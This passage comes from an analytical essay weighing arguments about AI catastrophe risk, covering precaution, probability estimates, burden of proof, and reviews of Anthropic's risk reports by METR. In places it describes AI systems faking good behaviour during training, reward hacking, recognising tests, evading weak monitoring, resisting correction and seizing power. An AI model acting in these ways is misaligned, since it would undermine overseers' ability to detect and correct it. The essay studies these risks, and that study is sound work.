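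Ngo compared this to refusing to build larger bombs because a large enough bomb would collapse into a black hole and destroy the Earth. The claim about black holes may be true, but it has almost nothing to do with why real bombs are dangerous. Similarly, he thought AI might kill everyone, but through inner misalignment, for which perfect optimisers were only a loose analogy.

Shah accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. If he knew that bombs above some unknown size would form a black hole, he would consider this a good reason to stop building bigger ones. Other sensible responses would be to look for a design that avoided the problem, or to get everyone to agree not to build bigger bombs. He added that his argument required only a system significantly better than people at pursuing goals, not a perfect one.

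Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how far away the danger is. We can ignore the black hole because we can calculate from physics that no bomb will come anywhere near the required size. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, so Shah's version of the example is fairer in that respect. But his version also relies on the assumption that making the system more powerful eventually leads to disaster, which Ngo denied. He said that even a vastly better training method would not produce a malicious superintelligence from a small set of labelled pictures, because nothing in that task rewards knowledge of the wider world.

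Ngo also questioned the use of a warning that contains no prediction. He gave the example that everyone will die if humanity forgets to eat next year, which is true but doesn't require anyone to act. Shah replied that getting people to eat takes no research, whereas nobody knew how to solve the problem he had described. Ngo answered that if every AI researcher accepted Shah's argument and then did exactly what they had already planned, Shah could not complain, because he had made no claim about where those plans would lead.

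Ngo is right that a warning of disaster unless people change course can guide action only if there is some real chance that they won't change course without a special effort. Shah partly filled this gap when he said that nobody had a solution. In the same discussion, he gave an 80% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive and, if it did, a 10% chance that many AI systems would have reason to seize power and would manage it together. This makes 8% overall, well above the 2% needed to justify waiting in the earlier table. But the 8% came from his judgement about how events would go and does not follow from the argument about specifications.

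A precautionary argument can therefore do without a precise figure. It still needs some reason to think that the figure is not negligible.

### What waiting would cost

Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, but he has recently put more emphasis on the harm delay could do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality, which will kill nearly everyone now alive within a century and which superintelligence might find ways to prevent.

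In his simplest model, launching superintelligence increases people's life expectancy even if the chance that it kills them is as high as 97%. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and disease. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

Bostrom does not consider a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model treats a person's thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first and does not account for how the gains are shared, so he adds more complicated models. He still finds that high risks are often worth taking for the sake of people now alive. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is almost ready and then pause briefly, although a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

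About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year pause in developing it would reduce expected deaths among people now alive if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Whether a pause would lower the risk that much depends on what researchers could learn in that year, and they could probably learn more with a nearly finished system to study.

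Bostrom limits the paper to the interests of existing people and warns that other factors matter too. Anyone who thinks extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future lives, should accept a longer delay. Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient can refuse an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. At 58, Haggstrom stands to gain from a cure for ageing, but in *Full speed ahead* he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

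Sunstein's objection has real force because delaying AI might cause deaths. A long ban on AI may fail Steel's consistency test if the damage condition is the loss of millions of lives, because the ban might itself cause that loss. It is more likely to pass if the condition is human extinction. The promised benefits of AI should meet the same standard of evidence as the dangers. The evidence that superintelligence would cure ageing is no stronger than the evidence that it would kill everyone, so it would be inconsistent to count the cure but dismiss the danger as speculation.

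In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges expects campaigns for a complete ban to cause a more immediate harm by making it harder to win support for better measures, such as safety testing and research into how models work. His argument relies on a guess about politics rather than a forecast about ageing.

### Survival stories and the size of a decision

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to put the burden of proof on people who think the risk is small. They ask how humanity would survive, instead of explaining how AI would destroy it. They find four main possibilities: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They see a serious difficulty with each. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement,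 but every country and company would gain from breaking it.

Suppose each of the four possibilities has a 50% chance of saving us if the previous ones have failed. The probability that all four fail is then 1 in 16, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability falls to 1 in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues think that to rule out any significant risk, someone would have to be unreasonably confident that these possibilities would save us.

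This exercise is useful because sceptics often don't say which story they believe. But changing the order of the questions does not provide evidence. The likelihood that powerful systems would have tolerable goals depends on what training does to goals, which the evolutionary and random-goal arguments could not settle. Cappelen and colleagues offer a different reason for pessimism, that AI systems and people would compete for scarce resources and that people would try to control the systems. That reason has to be judged on its own merits, whoever has the burden of proof.

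In a 2025 reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would require governments to ban dangerous AI, or even permit them to. What the principle supports depends on how many decisions we consider at once. Releasing one slightly more advanced model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle supports releasing it. But it probably supports caution when applied to all such releases together.

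If each release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, for example, a threshold of 1% per release would block none of them, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 releases is about 9.5%. Vredenburgh sees no basis in the principle itself for choosing between assessing each release separately and assessing them all together. She expects politicians to consider each release separately, given their record on climate change.

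Her objection is serious for any rule with a threshold. Calculating expected value works better, because it counts each small risk in proportion to its size. With the values in the table, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 units lowers the expected value of each release by a tenth of a unit, so the release has to be worth more than that. Legislators also have a natural reason to consider the combined risk, since they make rules for whole classes of activity. A government can limit factory smoke without considering whether one more puff would make anyone ill. The problem is harder for a single company, and for a single country if others continue.

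Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is more likely than calm reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh agrees but points out that some dangers may come without such a warning. Before the financial crisis, banks reduced their cash reserves for years without any visible effect, because a bank that ran short could borrow from others. Society could become dependent on AI in a similar way and seem robust until it suddenly failed. Relying on accidents also raises a moral problem, because a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would be using the victims as a means to an end.

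### Rules that follow evidence and rules that look for it

Newsom had a reasonable concern when he vetoed California's SB 1047 and asked for regulation based on empirical evidence. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he pointed out that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. If lawmakers guess wrong about where a danger lies, their rules can burden harmless systems and leave people falsely reassured about dangerous ones.

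Casper and colleagues, who oppose such a high standard of proof, agree that evidence is essential. But they note that calls for more evidence helped the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s delay regulation. They favour rules that would produce evidence by requiring developers to document their models, give outside testers access and report incidents.

The table helps to explain why such rules need less support than a ban. Suppose that a test costs 1 unit and reveals for certain whether advanced AI would be disastrous. Developers could then build it if it was safe and wait if it was not. Compared with building at once, the test saves 980 units whenever AI would have been disastrous, so it is worth paying for if

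980*p* > 1

or when *p* is more than about 0.1%. Waiting without a test made sense only above 2%. Real tests are imperfect, but even one that caught only half of the disasters, and never gave a false alarm, would be worthwhile above about 0.2%. Someone who believes that the risk is too small to justify a delay may therefore still have good reason to support compulsory testing.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall builds this idea into his version of the precautionary principle. He wants remedies to protect people and generate information, and he requires less evidence of a threat when the remedy is likely to teach us more about it. Toxicologists already use similar provisional rules. They usually set a limit for people by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, then replace that estimate when they have better information. Sachs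 (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, likewise values strong precaution partly because it makes firms investigate the risks of their products.

Governments could treat AI in much the same way. For instance, they might limit what a new type of agent may do without supervision and relax the limit as evidence of its reliability comes in. This would ease the evidence dilemma that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, because a provisional limit is easier to correct than a permanent one, provided that officials review it.

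Such rules cannot remove the dilemma, because tests detect only what they are designed to detect. Vredenburgh suggests checking how vulnerable whole social systems are to AI, much as central banks since the 2008 crisis have tested how commercial banks would cope with a sudden shock. Even these checks would help little with an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Conclusive evidence about such a system would arrive only with the disaster, so governments would have to decide beforehand how much inconclusive evidence is enough to act on.

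## The standards that a case for catastrophe should meet

Officials who have to act on inconclusive evidence need a way to tell good inconclusive arguments from bad ones. Critics of the case for AI catastrophe have proposed several standards, most of them sensible. But people usually apply these standards only to pessimists' arguments, and an argument that AI will be safe can fail them just as badly.

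### Testability

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits any observation. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When such systems appeared, the two argued that their theory had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology. They want predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof.

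A claim about superintelligent AI could be well supported if it followed from general principles that researchers can test on today's models. Astronomers have similar support for their prediction that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years. Nobody alive will be able to check that prediction, but we believe it because the same physics predicts the colour and brightness of other stars, which anyone with a good telescope can compare with the theory.

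Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has this support. Experiments since CoinRun have repeatedly shown that a system can learn to pursue something that merely correlated with its reward. Yudkowsky and Soares deserve only limited credit for this because, as a commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out, researchers knew about badly specified rewards before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI. In a 1998 paper, for example, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. The other part of the theory, that such errors become fatal once a system is powerful enough, has not had a comparable test.

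Another commenter replies that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how a model might fake good behaviour during training, a future model might work it out too. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but logic alone cannot show whether training would give a future model goals that lead it to fake good behaviour.

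S.K., a pseudonymous writer who went through the essay point by point, has a stronger reply to the observation that nobody catches chatbots plotting against humanity. No existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, the optimistic and pessimistic theories both predict peaceful chatbots, and seeing them should not change anyone's mind much. Both theories could still be testable in principle, but people need to look for observations on which they differ.

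A theory that accommodates every result also becomes less credible relative to a bolder theory that keeps being right, even if no result refutes it. Suppose developers publish the rate of severe misconduct for each new model. An optimist gives a 90% probability to a fall in the rate each time, while a pessimist says it could go either way and gives 50%. Each fall multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, so five falls multiply them by about 19. A single rise multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, which cancels almost three falls.

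Optimists have to take this kind of risk too. According to S.K., anyone who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion must hold either that such powerful systems are impossible or that people can make them safe with methods tested on weaker ones. Barnett and colleagues hold something like the second view, since they expect developers to keep finding and fixing problems. The uneven record of Anthropic's models in 2026 is some evidence against the version of this prediction in which every generation is safer than the last.

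Their claim that models have human drives is harder to test. People are kind to strangers but also blackmail, cheat and commit genocide, so almost anything a chatbot does will resemble something people do. S.K. suggests that GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which some Claude models shared, is an exception. To make this claim about human drives testable, its defenders would need to say in advance which behaviours would count against it.

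### Explicit premises

A case for catastrophe should also let readers see every step, and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI does this well. The table gives his probability for each of the six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the last column shows their running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI agents becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
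| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the total of about 5% in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Small increases in the individual probabilities can produce a change of that size because they multiply. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, doubles the total to about 10%.

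Yudkowsky thinks that arguments of this form tend to produce numbers that are too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver suggested a 50% chance for each stage, which gives less than 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

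Yudkowsky suggests several reasons for this. People are reluctant to give any single step a probability above 90%, even when it deserves one. They forget that reaching a late stage is evidence, since a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. They also overlook other routes to the same result. In Carlsmith's argument, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people's first attempts at control have failed, so the fifth premise should be more probable then than it would seem today. But damage on that scale would alarm every government, which might make the premise less probable.

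Dividing an outcome into steps can also bias a forecast towards catastrophe. Soares (2022) argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires six steps with an 80% chance each, its probability is 26%. If survival instead requires six such steps, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. The calculations differ only in which outcome the forecaster divided into steps. Forecasters should therefore do both and look for the reason when the answers disagree.

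An argument that leaves out its steps still depends on them. A vivid story about an AI takeover may depend on twenty assumptions that the reader never notices, and psychologists have found that adding details often makes a story seem more likely, even though it can only make the story less likely. Carlsmith's list is useful because it lets a critic say which step is wrong.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article sceptical of most claims about extinction, examines a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation looked for ways that AI could wipe out humanity. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few working warheads, but considered it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The article asks why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed could not also make more warheads. RAND's assumptions do seem to conflict,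 but that does not show which one to give up. If the AI could build warheads, the study becomes more alarming.

Unlike most arguments for safety, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has numbered premises. The company makes eight main claims about the danger from misaligned models, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in several other cases. It also lists weaknesses in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

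Anthropic supports the second of those claims with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Suppose each kind would look reassuring 30% of the time even if a model were badly misaligned. If they fail independently, all four would look reassuring in only 0.8% of such cases. But if a single cause, perhaps the model's skill at hiding its motives, can make all four misleading, the figure could be as high as 30%. Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can therefore also make a safety case look much stronger than it is.

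### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a careful argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the probability was minute. Ord and colleagues argued that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is right, so we also need to consider what happens if it is wrong. They did not claim to have found an error in the physics.

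Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first part covers the cases in which the argument is sound and the second part covers the rest.

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is unsound adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

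One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of how often experts make serious mistakes. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The same formula reduces the probability in an argument for danger. Suppose such an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, but has only a 30% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the risk is 5%. Then

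P(X) = 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32

A person who finds the argument more likely wrong than right should still put the risk at about 32%.

In the safety case, the total risk depends almost entirely on how high the risk would be if the argument failed. Lowering that figure from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 reduces the total from one in a million to about one in 90 million. In the danger case, lowering the corresponding figure from 5% to 0.1% only reduces the total from 32% to 29%. That total depends mainly on whether the argument is sound, so a critic has to attack its premises rather than insist that catastrophes are rare.

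The formula also limits how confident anyone can be of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Someone who gives the argument for this a 90% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 5% otherwise, cannot put the overall risk above 90.5%, even if a sound argument would make disaster certain. To reach 99%, they would have to be almost 99% sure that a long argument about machines nobody has built is sound.

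Extreme optimism has the same fault. Shapira's interview *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* features Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who puts the probability at literally zero. He argues that AI systems will compete in a market, where somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one of them from taking control of the future. If he is right to be 99% sure of this, and the risk is only 5% if he is mistaken, the total risk is still 0.05%, or one in 2,000, rather than zero. He also gives a 5% chance that people will have exchanged every human body for a silicon one by 2050, so part of his confidence comes from not counting that outcome as doom.

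One way to reduce the allowance for error is to add a second argument. If two safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. With the earlier figures, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But errors are often related. If the second argument has a 10% chance of being flawed when the first is, the total risk is about one in ten million. That is still a tenth of the risk with one argument, which is a reason to prefer safety cases that combine very different kinds of evidence.

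### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Every figure in these formulas needs a source. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The economist Tim Harford is similarly dismissive of made-up numbers in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). These figures can also easily change as people repeat them. Shendruk herself restates Hubinger's forecast as a chance of destruction by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 runs to 2036.

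The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases to count. An astronomer can use well-tested physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no such theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we have no good way to tell whose judgement about such an event is reliable.

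We can normally judge a forecaster's probabilities by checking whether she is calibrated, which means that the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This works well for rain and elections but badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of this is about 37% if the first forecaster's figures are right and about 90% if the second's are. The whole record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten. For human extinction there is only one event to forecast, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

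Debate does not seem to solve the problem either. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions. The typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading one another, but hardly changed their estimates. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report were even further apart. Soares put the overall risk above 77%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

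Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single figure from this range should decide a law. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's private hunch is not such a reason. But their argument applies to low estimates as much as high ones, so someone who accepts it cannot then call the risk negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake by recommending policies that would make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

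Governments rely on judgments of probability even when they don't write them down. An official who lets a project go ahead is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, and stating the figure lets other people criticise it. We can also score forecasts about intermediate steps. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in mathematics, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. This is weak evidence about whether capable systems will have bad goals, but it is a reason to distrust any low estimate that depends on slow progress.

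Some people use bets to reveal honest probabilities. A pessimist gains nothing from an ordinary bet on extinction, because he could never collect. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues therefore suggested that a sceptic pay him $1,000 in 2026 and get back twice as much, adjusted for interest, in 2035 if the world was still intact. The sceptic calculated that investments growing by 7.5% a year would turn each dollar into $1.92 over nine years. He also thought there was a 25% chance that the commenter would not pay, so he needed $2.56 back for each dollar (1.92 ÷ 0.75) to break even. Since he put the chance of human extinction this century far below 1%, the terms he needed depended mainly on investment returns and on how far he trusted the commenter to pay. Such a bet can show that people are sincere, but it is a poor measure of the risk.

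A forecast of exactly zero is the only kind we can reject without waiting to see what happens. Evidence changes a forecast by multiplying its odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who gave AI catastrophe zero probability would still have to give it zero probability after watching an AI system seize a country's army.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the burden of proof determines which side loses. A court that is unsure whether a defendant is guilty acquits him, but a regulator that is unsure whether a new drug is safe keeps it off the market. Both rules are sensible, because the court is trying to avoid convicting an innocent person and the regulator is trying to avoid approving a harmful drug.

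The people who built the first nuclear bomb accepted a burden of this kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. At high enough temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction would spread around the world.

In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that a patch of burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If losses always exceed gains, the patch cools and the fire goes out. They assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than it probably is, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains reached its minimum of about 1.6 only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs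 of the time could produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, denied that any such chance had remained. Even Compton's threshold is far below the risks that AI researchers now attribute to their own work. Hubinger's 10% estimate is more than 30,000 times as high, although it covers a whole industry over ten years rather than a single test.

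Haggstrom uses the Konopinski report to discuss what AI developers ought to show before they take risks with everyone's lives. The comparison is fair as a standard of responsibility but less useful as a model for the proof itself. The physicists knew which reaction to worry about and had equations for both sides of the balance, while AI researchers have no equation for the goals that training produces. The report is also an awkward example because it is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test. It remained secret for decades, so the people whose lives were at stake could not check the calculation.

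The nearest equivalents today are the risk reports that AI companies write about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of how Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in tests. In making that change, the company at least let evidence count against it.

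The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its success in training good behaviour.

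A safety case can reach the right conclusion and still give outsiders little reason to believe it if the company's methods often fail to detect high risk. Suppose a company's methods lead it to report a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is not. Someone who began with a 20% probability that the risk was not low should reduce it only to about 14% after reading the report. If the 60% figure were 5% instead, the same report would reduce that probability to about 1.4%.

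Outsiders also have to rely on evidence they cannot see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to block or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is of limited use for judging whether Claude can be trusted.

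A later review gave METR much more access, including staff interviews and data on unreleased models, but Anthropic then withheld much of the result from the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster too. That may be true, and the calculation about the atmosphere was kept secret for much the same reason. Withholding the details would be easier to accept if a public body with no stake in the company could see everything.

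Neither the pessimists nor their critics should be believed by default, and anyone who claims a probability of catastrophe close to 0% or 100% needs a correspondingly strong argument. When deciding who may act, however, more of the burden of proof should fall on whoever exposes other people to the danger, since those people have not agreed to it and may get little of the profit. Developers still should not have to prove their systems safe beyond all doubt, which nobody can do for any technology. A government that wants to stop the work also has to show that its remedy would help.

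Developers should also have to prove more as their systems become more capable. A company whose model is too weak to cause a catastrophe can rely on that fact, much as the physicists relied on the limited size of their bombs, but only until its models improve. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For later models, Anthropic will need better evidence about their goals or about its ability to control them, which is where Jurkovic and colleagues found its case weakest.
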